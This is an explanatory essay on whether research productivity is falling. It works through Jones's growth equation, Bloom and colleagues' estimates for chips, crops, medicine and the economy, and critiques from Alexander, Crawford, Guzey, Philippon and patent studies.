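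Basnet and Magee also cite Benson and Magee, who earlier found no correlation between a domain's improvement rate and its number of patents or rate of patenting. Benson and Magee compare science and invention to a rising sea that lifts every technology. On this account, more research overall would speed up every domain, even if research within one domain made little difference to that domain. The claim that effort doesn't matter is therefore about why some technologies improve faster than others, not about whether progress would continue if the world stopped hiring researchers.

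Patents are a poor measure of effort because they record successes. Suppose 100 engineers produce 50 patents a year, and a decade later it takes 200 engineers to produce 50. Effort has doubled, but the patent count is flat. This is what should happen if ideas get harder to find, so exponential progress with a steady number of patents doesn't show that the number of researchers was steady. Bloom and colleagues avoid this problem for chips by estimating the number of researchers from research spending.

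Singh and colleagues found that the size of a domain, measured by its number of patents, explains only about 2% of the variation in their estimated rates of improvement. However, they estimated those rates from patents, and their method adjusts each patent's centrality for the size of its patent class, which could remove some of the relationship they were looking for. They reply that their domains cut across the classes, so a real effect could still have appeared. They did find a small effect, with each additional 10,000 patents associated with an extra 4.5 percentage points of improvement a year.

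Semi-endogenous theory ties long-run growth to the growth in the number of researchers, so comparing large domains with small ones also doesn't test it. Suppose one technology has 100 researchers and another has 1,000, both numbers grow by 5% a year, and β and λ are 1 in both cases. Both technologies will eventually improve by about 5% a year, so finding that the one with more researchers improves no faster would not be evidence against the theory.

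Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, tried a different approach with 18 products, including cars, refrigerators and personal computers. They reasoned that if competition drives improvement, progress should be fast while firms rush into a new market and slow down once it matures. They found no slowdown in the later stages, which supports the idea that technical characteristics set the rate. But the study infers research intensity from the market's stage, and a company that sells to most households may have more money for research than it did when the product was new.

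### Time, production or research

An older explanation is that improvement depends on experience. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. This became known as Wright's law. Wright studied the repeated manufacture of fixed designs, but people now apply the law to whole technologies, including ones whose designs change. In the general form of Moore's law, cost instead falls by a constant percentage each year.

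The two laws make the same predictions if production grows exponentially. Suppose the logarithm of a product's cost falls by 0.10 a year while, in log terms, cumulative production grows by 30% a year and cumulative research by 10%. Then cost falls about 10% a year, falls 21% with each doubling of production, and halves with each doubling of research. All three descriptions fit the record perfectly, and more decades of the same growth wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

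Causation can also run backwards, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. According to Singh and colleagues, the economist William Nordhaus showed in 2014 that separating learning from technological change that would have happened anyway poses a fundamental statistical problem. In the example above, the record would show a learning curve even if experience had no effect on cost.

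Forecasting tests have not settled the matter. Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law in 2013. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind, and Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount, as one would expect if production had mostly grown at a steady rate.

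To separate the explanations, researchers need cases where one of the three quantities changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to progress. War is one such case, since governments order weapons whether or not they are getting cheaper. Singh and colleagues report that Lafond and others, in a 2020 study, attributed the fall in the cost of military products during the Second World War about equally to experience and to a separate time trend. This is evidence that production matters, but the time trend could include the effects of research.

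A clean test of whether research drives progress would need records of performance, production and the number of researchers for the same technology, before and after a large change in research funding. In the earlier example, suppose that research spending stops growing but production keeps growing as before. Past research adds up to ten years' worth of spending at the current level, so total research doubles in the next ten years. Performance also doubles if research is the cause, but grows by a factor of 2.7 if time or production is the cause. After thirty years, the factors are 4 and 20 respectively.

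Even this test would take a long time. Farmer and Lafond's data suggest that a technology improving by 10% a year typically has random yearly changes of about the same size. After ten years, the two predictions would differ by only about one standard deviation of the accumulated random changes, and after thirty years by about three. Researchers could get an answer sooner by pooling data on many technologies whose funding changed at different times.

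## The view that each further percentage takes more research

When Charles Jones objected in 1995 that American research had grown far faster than American productivity, he also proposed a revision of Romer's equation. He kept the idea that growth comes from research but dropped the assumption that research stays equally productive as technology improves. This is the semi-endogenous theory that Ha and Howitt tested.

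### Jones's equation

In Romer's model, A rises each year by α × S × A. Jones put an exponent on each of the last two terms:

dA/dt = α × S^λ × A^(1−β),

where dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

**yearly growth of A = α × S^λ ÷ A^β.**

The parallel exponent, λ, measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. Twice as many people make progress twice as fast if λ = 1, but only 1.68 times as fast if λ = 0.75, perhaps because some of them duplicate one another's work. The difficulty exponent, β, means the same as before, and the equation reduces to Romer's when λ = 1 and β = 0.

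Two opposite effects determine β. Researchers can use everything their predecessors found, which makes progress easier, but their predecessors probably made the easiest discoveries first. Slate Star Codex compares the discoveries of two chemical elements. The discoverer of phosphorus found it in his own urine in the seventeenth century. An international team made element 117 by taking an unstable isotope from an American laboratory, having it mounted on a film in one Russian city and bombarding it in another. They detected the new element for a few milliseconds.

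If β is 1, each researcher adds a fixed amount to A every year, as if ideas were additive. If β is between 0 and 1, a researcher's yearly contribution rises with A, but less than proportionally. If β is above 1, the contribution shrinks even in absolute terms as A rises.

For growth to stay constant, S^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, S^λ grows at λn. If A grows at a rate g, A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

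**steady growth of A = λn ÷ β.**

With λ = 1, β = 3 and 3% more researchers every year, A grows at 1% a year in the long run. If it starts out growing faster, its growth slows toward that rate. At 2% growth, A^β rises by 6% a year while S rises by only 3%, so growth falls to 1.6% after ten years and 1.1% after fifty.

In the formula, steady growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, not on the number itself. In the example, permanently increasing the number of researchers by 10%, with n unchanged, would lift growth from 1% to 1.1%. Growth would then drift back toward 1%, leaving A about 3% higher than it would otherwise have been.

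### A constant staff in the Jones model

If the number of researchers doesn't grow, n is 0 and the formula gives a steady growth rate of zero, but progress doesn't stop.

With S constant, α × S^λ is also constant. Call it c, so that dA/dt = c × A^(1−β). It helps to look at A^β instead of A. By the chain rule of calculus, A^β rises at the rate

β × A^(β−1) × dA/dt = β × A^(β−1) × c × A^(1−β) = βc.

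The powers of A cancel, so A^β rises by the same amount every year. If A starts at 1, then c is the initial growth rate, g₀, and after t years A^β = 1 + βg₀t. Hence

A = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β), and **growth after t years = g₀ ÷ (1 + βg₀t).**

The growth rate falls to half its initial value after 1/(βg₀) years and to a third after twice as long. It never reaches zero, and A has no upper limit. How far this is from exponential growth depends on β, and estimating β requires records of both progress and research.

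### Counting effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues collected such records for chips, crops, diseases, companies and the whole American economy. They define an idea as whatever raises A by a constant percentage, a choice some critics dispute. Under this definition, a fall in ideas per researcher is the same as a fall in percentage growth per researcher. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

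They convert research spending into effective researchers by dividing it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If those earnings average $50,000, a company that spends $100 million on research has 2,000 effective researchers. Some of the money goes to equipment, so this is the number of people the company could hire with its research budget rather than the number it employs.

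Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) measured chip research by adding up the research budgets of more than 35 companies, as they explain in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*. Companies like Intel and Fairchild made little except semiconductors, but IBM and Toshiba made many other things. To estimate how much of each company's research was on semiconductors, they used the share of its patents that fell in the semiconductor class.

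The effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistors per chip grew at about 35% a year throughout, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much percentage growth in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year on average, halving about every ten years.

The factor of 18 depends on whose research counts. Stricter and looser ways of assigning the budgets give factors from 8 to 26, according to Bloom and colleagues, and Intel alone gives 347. Intel was three years old in 1971, so its figure reflects the growth of a young company more than the difficulty of improving chips. Using the semiconductor industry's TFP growth instead of transistor counts gives a fall by a factor of 5 to 13. Research productivity therefore falls by at least a factor of 5 in every version.

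Errors in measuring progress are also unlikely to explain the result. If research productivity had been constant, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth. That is 630% a year in log terms, or more than a 500-fold annual increase in transistors. Even if the measurements missed a hundred percentage points of annual growth, the conclusion would change little.

### Crops, companies, medicine and the economy

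The crop figures in the table include only research on the seeds themselves, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The company figures cover 469 publicly traded American firms.

| Case | Rise in effective researchers | Fall in research productivity | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3% |
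| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.1% |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 3.4% |
| Companies, over three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 11.1% |
| US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 5.1% |

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in crops by yield per acre, because output per farmer also depends on tractors and other machinery. Yields of all four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For corn, research productivity fell by a larger factor than the number of researchers rose, so yield growth fell by more than half.

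Cotton is the one exception. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, cotton's research effort rose only 1.7-fold and its research productivity *rose* by 1.3% a year. This might lend some support to the view that research productivity is constant, but it is weak evidence, because weather and pests affect yields a good deal and the result holds for only one crop out of four, under one of two definitions.

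The evidence from companies is broad but crude. It measures progress mainly by sales growth, which can rise after a good advertising campaign or fall when a new competitor appears. Many companies also join the stock market when they are small and growing quickly, so some slowdown is normal even if their research is going well. Bloom and colleagues repeated the analysis with census data on American manufacturers. They found that research productivity fell by 6.0% a year when they counted scientists directly instead of dividing research budgets by wages.

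Life expectancy rises by a roughly steady number of years per decade, not by a steady percentage, so for medicine Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the years of life saved through lower death rates from a disease. They measured research by the number of publications. For heart disease, publications about clinical trials rose 24-fold, and the years of life saved per publication fell 25-fold. For breast cancer, the factors were 16 and 23. For all cancers together, the fall was only fivefold, or a factor of 1.2 when all publications were counted.

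Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s before declining. Discoveries in a young field may make further ones easier for a time, and records that begin later would miss that period. Bloom and colleagues considered other technologies, including solar panels and genome sequencing, but couldn't measure the research that went into them. Their cases are therefore mostly mature technologies with good records, and β could be lower in newer ones.

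For the economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by TFP growth and research by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films. A count of American researchers follows nearly the same path, so including these other products doesn't seem to affect the result. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41 because research effort rose by a factor of 23 and TFP growth slowed by a factor of less than 2.

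### Estimating β

β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of A. For chips, this is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. For the American economy it is a little over 3, because research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%. For companies it is about 1.

These estimates depend on wages, since slower wage growth would imply a larger number of effective researchers. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less talented. If so, wages for a given level of talent rose faster than the average graduate's wage. Bloom and colleagues allowed for this by adding 1% a year to wage growth. With this adjustment, β stayed at 0.2 for chips, fell to 2.5 for the economy, and was still between 5.5 and 6.4 for seed research on corn, soybeans and wheat.

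β is hard to compare between domains because its value depends on what A measures. If engineers measured progress by the number of transistors that fit along one edge of a chip, a fourfold rise in transistors per chip would count as only a doubling, and the same history would give β = 0.4 instead of 0.2. But even a value several times as large would leave β for chips well below β for the economy.

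Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the benchmark, much as Webb's critics did at the conference. The choice of benchmark matters enormously for chips. Transistors per chip increased roughly three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971. Someone who thought of ideas as additive would call this a very large rise in productivity.

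The objection fails for the economy as a whole. At 1.5% a year, TFP roughly triples in 75 years, far too little to offset a 41-fold fall, so each researcher's contribution has fallen more than tenfold even in absolute terms. The objection therefore works only where β is below 1, and chips are the clearest example among the cases with large declines.

### What the records can't separate

All these values of β assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues make this assumption because economists don't agree on a better value and because dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less skilled researchers. They also note that a different λ wouldn't change how fast research has to grow to keep progress steady. At the observed rate, chip research would still have to double every ten years.

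However, λ does affect how much progress would have slowed with a constant staff. Steady growth equals λn/β. In the history of chips, the number of researchers grew 6.8% a year and transistors grew 35%, which determines only the ratio of λ to β. The data therefore fit λ = 1 with β = 0.2 as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1. With a constant staff, progress would slow from 35% a year to 21% after ten years in the first case, but only to 26% in the second.

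If λ were 0, extra researchers would contribute nothing, β would also be 0, and the 1971 staff could have kept up Moore's Law alone. Someone at the conference that Slate Star Codex describes suggested something close to this, that a few brilliant people do all the important work, that they are already in the field, and that everyone hired since has added to the headcount but not to progress. This view is extreme and would mean that companies have wasted a great deal of money, but two smooth exponential curves can't rule it out, just as they can't separate the effects of research from those of time or production.

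The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. With λ = 1, r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research doubles. For chips, r is about 5, so doubling all the research ever done on them would multiply transistors per chip by 2⁵, or 32. For the economy, r is about a third, so doubling cumulative research would raise TFP by 26%.

### What a constant staff would have achieved

The table applies the constant-staff formula with λ = 1, using β = 0.2 for chips and β = 3 for the economy. The columns headed "if growth held" show the results if research productivity had stayed constant. Chips start at 35% growth and the economy at 2%, both in log terms.

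| Years | Chip growth | Transistors per chip | If growth held | Economic growth | TFP | If growth held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 21% | 14 | 33 | 1.25% | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 15% | 80 | 1,100 | 0.9% | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| 40 | 9% | 790 | 1.2 million | 0.6% | 1.50 | 2.23 |

If the chip industry had kept its 1971 staff until 2014, then according to the formula a chip in 2014 would have had about a thousand times as many transistors as one in 1971, instead of about three million times as many. The real industry passed a thousandfold increase around 1991, so the smaller staff would have been more than twenty years behind by 2014. A thousandfold increase would still be extraordinary for most technologies.

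Of the cases with a measured decline, chips have the lowest β and so come closest to the case where a constant staff is enough. People often cite them as the best example of ideas getting harder to find because the 18-fold figure is so striking. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because its rate of decline is β times the growth rate of A, and A was growing at 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues add that a low β makes extra research worthwhile, which may be why the industry expanded its research so fast.

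"Closest" here refers to how much improvement comes before growth slows, rather than how long that takes. With a constant staff, growth in transistors per chip would halve after about 14 years and economic growth after about 17. By the time growth had halved, transistors per chip would have increased 32-fold and TFP by only 26%.

### Is constant progress the natural expectation?

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, argues that everyone should have expected exponentially increasing research to produce constant progress, and that any other outcome is almost inconceivable. He thinks there is nothing to fix, while most of the people at the conference treated falling research productivity as a problem that better institutions could solve.

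He argues by working out what would have happened if progress had kept pace with the number of researchers. Life expectancy at 65 was rising by about two years per decade in 1930. Had it kept pace with the number of biomedical researchers, it would have been rising by ten years per decade by about 1955, and people would have stopped dying of old age. Psychology began with Wilhelm Wundt and a few colleagues. If ten of them made ten discoveries important enough for an introductory textbook, a hundred thousand psychologists today should make a hundred thousand per generation. He estimates that ancient Greece had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, and doubts that modern scientists make a thousand times as many great discoveries.

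These examples are good evidence against a constant λ of 1 and β of 0 across all of science. Many of them start from small numbers of people, so they also cover the early years that Bloom and colleagues' records leave out. Alexander also uses them to choose between explanations. Bad universities can't explain a decline that has lasted since Athens, and if only geniuses mattered, a larger population should still have produced more of them. He concludes that the easy discoveries were made first.

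But some of Alexander's examples would show the same result even if research were as productive as ever. An introductory textbook has a limited number of pages, so the number of discoveries that deserve a page can't rise ten-thousandfold, no matter what psychologists find. His comparison of Shakespeare with modern writers, which he admits is hard to judge, has the same problem, because only a few writers can be at the top of a ranking. Marathon times, another of his examples, are limited by the human body.

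A more serious difficulty is that "constant progress" doesn't predict a particular rate. The number of researchers working on chips grew by 6.8% a year and transistor counts by 35%, while the number of researchers in the whole economy grew by 4.3% and TFP by about 1.5%. Alexander's default fits both cases, and would still fit if the two rates of progress were swapped. In Jones's model, progress is constant only if the number of researchers keeps growing at the same rate, and the rate of progress also depends on λ and β. The straight lines come from steady growth in the number of researchers, and they should bend if that growth slows.

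Someone at the conference objected, roughly, that the number of researchers can't grow exponentially forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher, and asked whether science will therefore stagnate. Alexander replied that people who bet against long-running trends have a poor record. For example, a sensible person in 1970 would have laughed at the idea of a million transistors on a chip, and a sensible ancient Greek would have laughed at the idea of the modern economy. He added that AI may remove the shortage of researchers.

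The reply is weaker than the objection. Alexander picked trends that continued, and he concedes that others have broken, including Moore's Law more recently. Chips kept improving partly because the industry hired 18 times as many researchers, so we can't tell from their record what happens when hiring stops. But the objector also exaggerated in saying that science would collapse. With β = 3 and no further increase in researchers, growth would fall gradually, from 2% to 0.5% after fifty years.

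### Reinvesting a constant share

Jason Crawford agrees with Alexander that ideas get harder to find but denies that growth has to slow down as a result. In The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline*, he describes an economy that invests 10% of its output in growth each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested. The economy gains 3% a year, and its growth is exponential because 10% of a larger economy is a larger investment. Investment therefore rises without any special effort, and the increase makes up for lower productivity if research becomes less productive.

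He also compares research to a start-up. A successful start-up may grow exponentially for years while hiring many more employees, and no manager would divide the percentage growth in revenue by the number of employees and worry that the result was falling.

The comparison assumes what is in dispute. A start-up needs more staff partly because each employee can serve only so many customers. A better chip design is nonrival, so it has no such limit. β is meant to measure whether designers are more like Romer's engineers or a start-up's customer-service team.

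Reinvestment also doesn't keep growth from slowing, as Crawford needs it to. If the population is constant, wages rise along with output, so spending a constant share of output on research pays for a constant effective staff. The growth rate then falls if β is above 0.

To increase its effective number of researchers, a country must have more people or devote a larger share of its output to research. America did both. According to Slate Star Codex, its population has grown about 2.5-fold since 1930, and the share of people with college degrees has risen fivefold. That share can't keep rising like this for long, because it can't exceed 100%.

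Crawford acknowledges that exponential growth needs more researchers as well as more money, and so eventually a growing population. He cites projections that the world's population will level off at about eleven billion by 2100, and hopes that higher birth rates, settlements on other planets, enhanced human intelligence or AI might help. His position is therefore much closer to Jones's than his title suggests, because he treats exponential growth as the baseline for an economy whose research staff also grows exponentially.

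He is more convincing when he says that falling research productivity can't by itself explain why economic growth has slowed in recent decades, because it was probably also falling in the early twentieth century, when growth was fast. In Jones's model, a slowdown requires the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which has happened in some countries. Bloom and colleagues report that the number of American researchers grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 but by only 2.1% from 2002 to 2014. In Japan, growth in the number of researchers fell from 3.3% to 0.5%.

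Ideas cross borders, so the worldwide number of researchers probably matters more than any one country's. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers in the OECD countries, China and Russia together rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3% a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, productivity can grow about 1% a year for as long as the number of researchers keeps rising at that rate.

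## Whether an idea is worth a fixed percentage

The 18-fold fall in chip research productivity depends on counting each idea as a fixed percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues say that ideas have no natural unit and that their choice is "just a convenient definition". If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became far more productive according to the same records.

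### Chips in two units

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, work out both results. They calculate that chips were gaining transistors 1,155,546 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher therefore added 64,197 times as many transistors per chip in a year. (The rise in transistors is smaller than the three-million-fold rise given earlier because it corresponds to log growth of 32% a year instead of 35%, and the difference compounds over 43 years.)

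The choice of unit makes no difference to what a constant staff would achieve, although Guzey and colleagues conclude that it decides the result. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, each researcher's percentage contribution is proportional to 1/A^β and the absolute contribution to A^(1−β). If A rises 1,155,546-fold and β is 0.207, the percentage contribution falls 18-fold and the absolute one rises 64,197-fold. People counting transistors or percentages would therefore estimate the same β and predict the same slowdown if hiring stopped.

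Guzey and colleagues draw a similar distinction with invented figures for wheat. A constant number of researchers raises yields by 3% in 1970, when an acre produces 100 bushels, but by only 2% in 2010, when it produces about 270. Percentage growth per researcher has fallen by a third, but the annual gain has risen from 3 bushels to 5.4. If each idea adds a fixed number of bushels, perhaps because heavier crops attract more pests, ideas have become 80% easier to find. Guzey and colleagues accept that the form of an idea doesn't affect whether a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth.

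In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and his co-authors say this was their main question. They focus on exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They add that if exponentially growing research produces only linear progress, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

The reply is right about exponential growth, but it is a weaker defence of how the four economists described their results to the public. In *MIT Sloan Management Review*, they wrote that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find". A fall in percentage growth per researcher can't establish that, because each researcher might be finding as many ideas as ever, with each idea worth a smaller percentage.

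### Crops and life expectancy

Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues change the unit of progress from case to case. Crop yields and life expectancy both rose roughly linearly, but Bloom and colleagues measured progress in percentages for crops and in years of life for medicine.

The treatment is inconsistent, but making it consistent wouldn't reverse the results. If yields rise by the same number of bushels every year, the bushels added per researcher fall by the same factor that the number of researchers grows, which is 23 for corn and 6 for wheat. Measured in percentages, productivity falls by factors of 52 and 12. The choice hardly matters in medicine, because one extra year is 1.4% of a life expectancy of 72 and 1.3% of a life expectancy of 78. When Guzey and colleagues scored medical progress in percentages, research productivity still fell by a factor of 1.9.

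They do reverse the result for medicine by using a third unit. The risk of death rises steeply with age, so they suggest treating life expectancy as the logarithm of the number of ideas. Each extra year of life then takes about 2.7 times as many ideas as the year before, and research productivity rises 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. The biology may well be right, but nobody has counted these ideas. Any slowdown in research productivity disappears if one assumes that each idea achieves less and less, but a fixed number of researchers would still add fewer years of life each decade.

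Guzey and colleagues' best point is that choosing the unit to fit the trend decides the answer in advance. If output is counted as constant whether progress is linear or exponential, research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. This is a fair criticism of the medical case. It applies less to chips, crops and TFP, because percentage growth there could have risen in proportion to research but didn't.

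### Could better measurement remove the decline?

Guzey and colleagues next try to remove the fall in chip research productivity without changing the unit. They start from the eightfold rise in researchers that Bloom and colleagues get under their strictest count. They suppose that half of semiconductor research no longer concerns transistor density, which leaves a fourfold rise. They then suppose that the typical researcher has slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability and finds a quarter as many ideas, which removes the remaining rise. Finally, they suppose that growing company bureaucracy has made research twice as hard, so the effective number of researchers has halved.

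The exercise shows that the size of the decline is uncertain, but its last three steps are guesses that all shift the estimate in the same direction. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed to double transistor counts stayed constant.

Guzey and colleagues have better evidence against TFP as a measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while transistors per chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose 16%. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. TFP also leaves out most of the value of free services. To illustrate this, they ask readers who earn $200,000 whether they would rather give up the internet or half their salary.

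Suppose everyone would give up half their salary to keep the internet. The internet would then have done as much good as a doubling of income over thirty years, and counting it would add 2.3 percentage points to annual growth. But if research productivity had stayed constant, the 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s would have raised growth to more than 30% a year, even from a starting rate of 1.5%. Counting missing benefits on the scale of the internet would therefore change the history of growth a great deal but still leave most of the decline in research productivity.

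### Philippon's straight lines

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP has never grown exponentially for long. In his model, TFP rises by the same amount, b, every year:

A after t years = A₀ + bt.

With American TFP in 1947 set to 1, b is 0.0245. Growth therefore starts at 2.45% a year, falls to half that after 41 years, when TFP has doubled, and is about 0.9% by 2019. On this view, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s occurs because TFP rises by a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of its growing level.

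Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983, George and Daniela, who both have the American figures from 1947 onward. George fits an exponential curve and Daniela a straight line, and both fit well. When they extend their lines to 2019, Daniela's forecast stays close to the actual figures and George's is much too high. The two models diverge slowly. If growth starts at 2% a year, the exponential forecast is less than 2% above the linear one after ten years, but 19% above it after thirty-six.

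Philippon's main test covers 23 mostly rich countries from 1890 to 2019. For each year, it updates both models' estimates of the current trend and uses them to forecast TFP ten years ahead. The additive model had the smaller typical error in all 23 countries, and the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger on average. Even in Taiwan, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, the path was close to a straight line.

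The lines do change slope occasionally. With American TFP in 1890 set to 1, the yearly gain was 0.017 until about 1933 and 0.057 afterwards. Philippon attributes this change to the spread of electricity, and he infers earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830 from records of British income. He therefore proposes a hybrid model in which TFP grows linearly within each era, and each year there is a 0.5% to 1% chance that a technology like electricity starts a new one. The yearly gain in the new era is some percentage of the level of TFP when that era begins.

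This hybrid can produce exponential growth over very long periods. Suppose a new era begins every century and the yearly gain is 2% of TFP at the start of the era. TFP then triples every century, from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27, though growth within each century is linear. Ordinary ideas might be additive while a few great inventions are multiplicative. But three breaks are too few to show that new eras arrive at a steady rate or bring a constant percentage. In Philippon's estimates, the new yearly gain rose from 0.35% of TFP in 1650 to 0.82% in 1830 and 3.3% in the 1930s.

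### Replies to Philippon

A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a LessWrong critique. According to the commenter, the critique found that exponentials do better over longer periods if the comparison is fair, and attributed the success of straight lines in recent data mostly to assumptions about random errors. An exponential model usually assumes that shocks grow in proportion to TFP, while an additive one assumes that they stay the same size. A test comparing the two may therefore favor the model that better describes the shocks rather than the one that better describes growth.

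In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) provide a partial answer. They let the trend in each model drift over time, gave the exponential model a starting weight of 90%, and adjusted the weights according to how well each model forecast American TFP ten years ahead. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, partly because of the break around 1930, but by 2022 nearly all the weight was on the additive model. Its central forecasts were also more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.068 compared with 0.158 for the exponential model, so its advantage doesn't come only from how it predicts the size of shocks.

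The additive model also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries after 1950. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Jones and colleagues say the international figures fit the additive model but not the exponential one.

The value of an idea is also hard to read from TFP because TFP is what remains after economists subtract other contributions from output growth, as The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains. Its path therefore depends on what they subtract. Philippon gets a straight line for American TFP when he counts better education as part of it, but the line bends slightly downward when he doesn't.

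Economists can also express technology as a multiplier on labour alone. If capital's share of income is 30%, this multiplier equals TFP raised to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If each idea adds a fixed amount to TFP, TFP rises in a straight line but the multiplier curves upward, so each idea adds more to the multiplier than the one before. Neither measure is obviously the right one.

### A constant staff with additive growth

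In Philippon's equation for research, the yearly rise in TFP depends only on how much research people do. A fixed number of researchers therefore adds the same amount to TFP every year, which corresponds to β = 1 in Jones's equation. The table compares this case with constant research productivity (β = 0) and with the previous section's estimate for the American economy (β = 3). TFP starts at 1 and growth at 2%.

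| Years | TFP, β = 0 | TFP, β = 1 | Growth, β = 1 | TFP, β = 3 | Growth, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 0.7% | 1.9 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 55 | 5.0 | 0.4% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

Output per hour keeps rising even when TFP growth is additive. Better technology also makes it worthwhile to use more machinery, so output per hour rises roughly as TFP to the power 1.43. With β = 1, it would be 2.7 times its starting level after 50 years, 4.8 times after 100 and 10 times after 200. Each generation would gain more than the last in dollars, though less in percentages.

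However, a constant staff probably wouldn't achieve even linear growth. American TFP has risen along a roughly straight line since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. If extra research helps at all, a constant staff would have produced shrinking yearly gains. Philippon acknowledges that his model doesn't necessarily solve the puzzle of falling research productivity. Jones and colleagues say their results suggest a value equivalent to β close to 1, but a straight line implies this only if research effort is constant or has no effect. β = 3 is a better guide to what a constant staff could do because it accounts for the growth in research effort.

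### Counting patents

Transistor counts and TFP measure the results of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured ideas more directly in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by following the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They found that the average number of patents per unit of research input rose. A 10% increase in a firm's research was also accompanied by at least as large a percentage increase in patents in later decades as in earlier ones.

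An article in the magazine Asterisk gives figures from the 2025 version of the paper. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was 50% higher than in 1977, though the ratio varies so much that the true change could be zero. The ratio fell among publicly traded companies. The increase across all firms therefore depends on including companies that many earlier studies left out.

Patents range from trivial changes to the telephone, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents. Their wording is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. The top 5% by this measure include the elevator, the typewriter and frozen food. Asterisk reports that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

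If patents are a fair count of ideas, the growth identity implies that each idea now adds less to measured growth. The rates Bloom and colleagues report imply that the number of American researchers rose about 2.5-fold between 1981 and 2014. If each researcher kept finding as many ideas as before and growth stayed the same, an idea that was worth 1% in 1981 would have been worth about 0.4% in 2014.

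The problem remains even if each idea adds a fixed amount to TFP instead of a fixed percentage. In that case, 2.5 times as many ideas would have made the yearly gain in TFP 2.5 times as large. In Philippon's figures, the average American gain rose by only about a sixth, from 0.023 a year in 1947 to 1990 to 0.027 in 1991 to 2019. So either the typical idea has become less valuable even in absolute terms, or something stops the economy from using it fully.

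### Are good ideas going unused?

Fort and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and that this relationship stayed fairly steady. It should have weakened if each patent had become less useful to the firm that owned it. The growth that remained after they allowed for patents did decline.

But this evidence comes from individual firms, which can improve their results by taking business from competitors. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns to research rose sharply. They also concluded that research was becoming obsolete faster and that rivalry between firms had increased. A new product may earn its maker a great deal until a competitor overtakes it, so high returns for individual firms don't show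 how much each idea adds to the economy.

Asterisk argues that ideas have become harder to sell. A company might develop excellent seeds that farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or don't want to take the risk. Yields would then stagnate even though the research had succeeded. The article cites a study by the economist Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity kept growing as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share.

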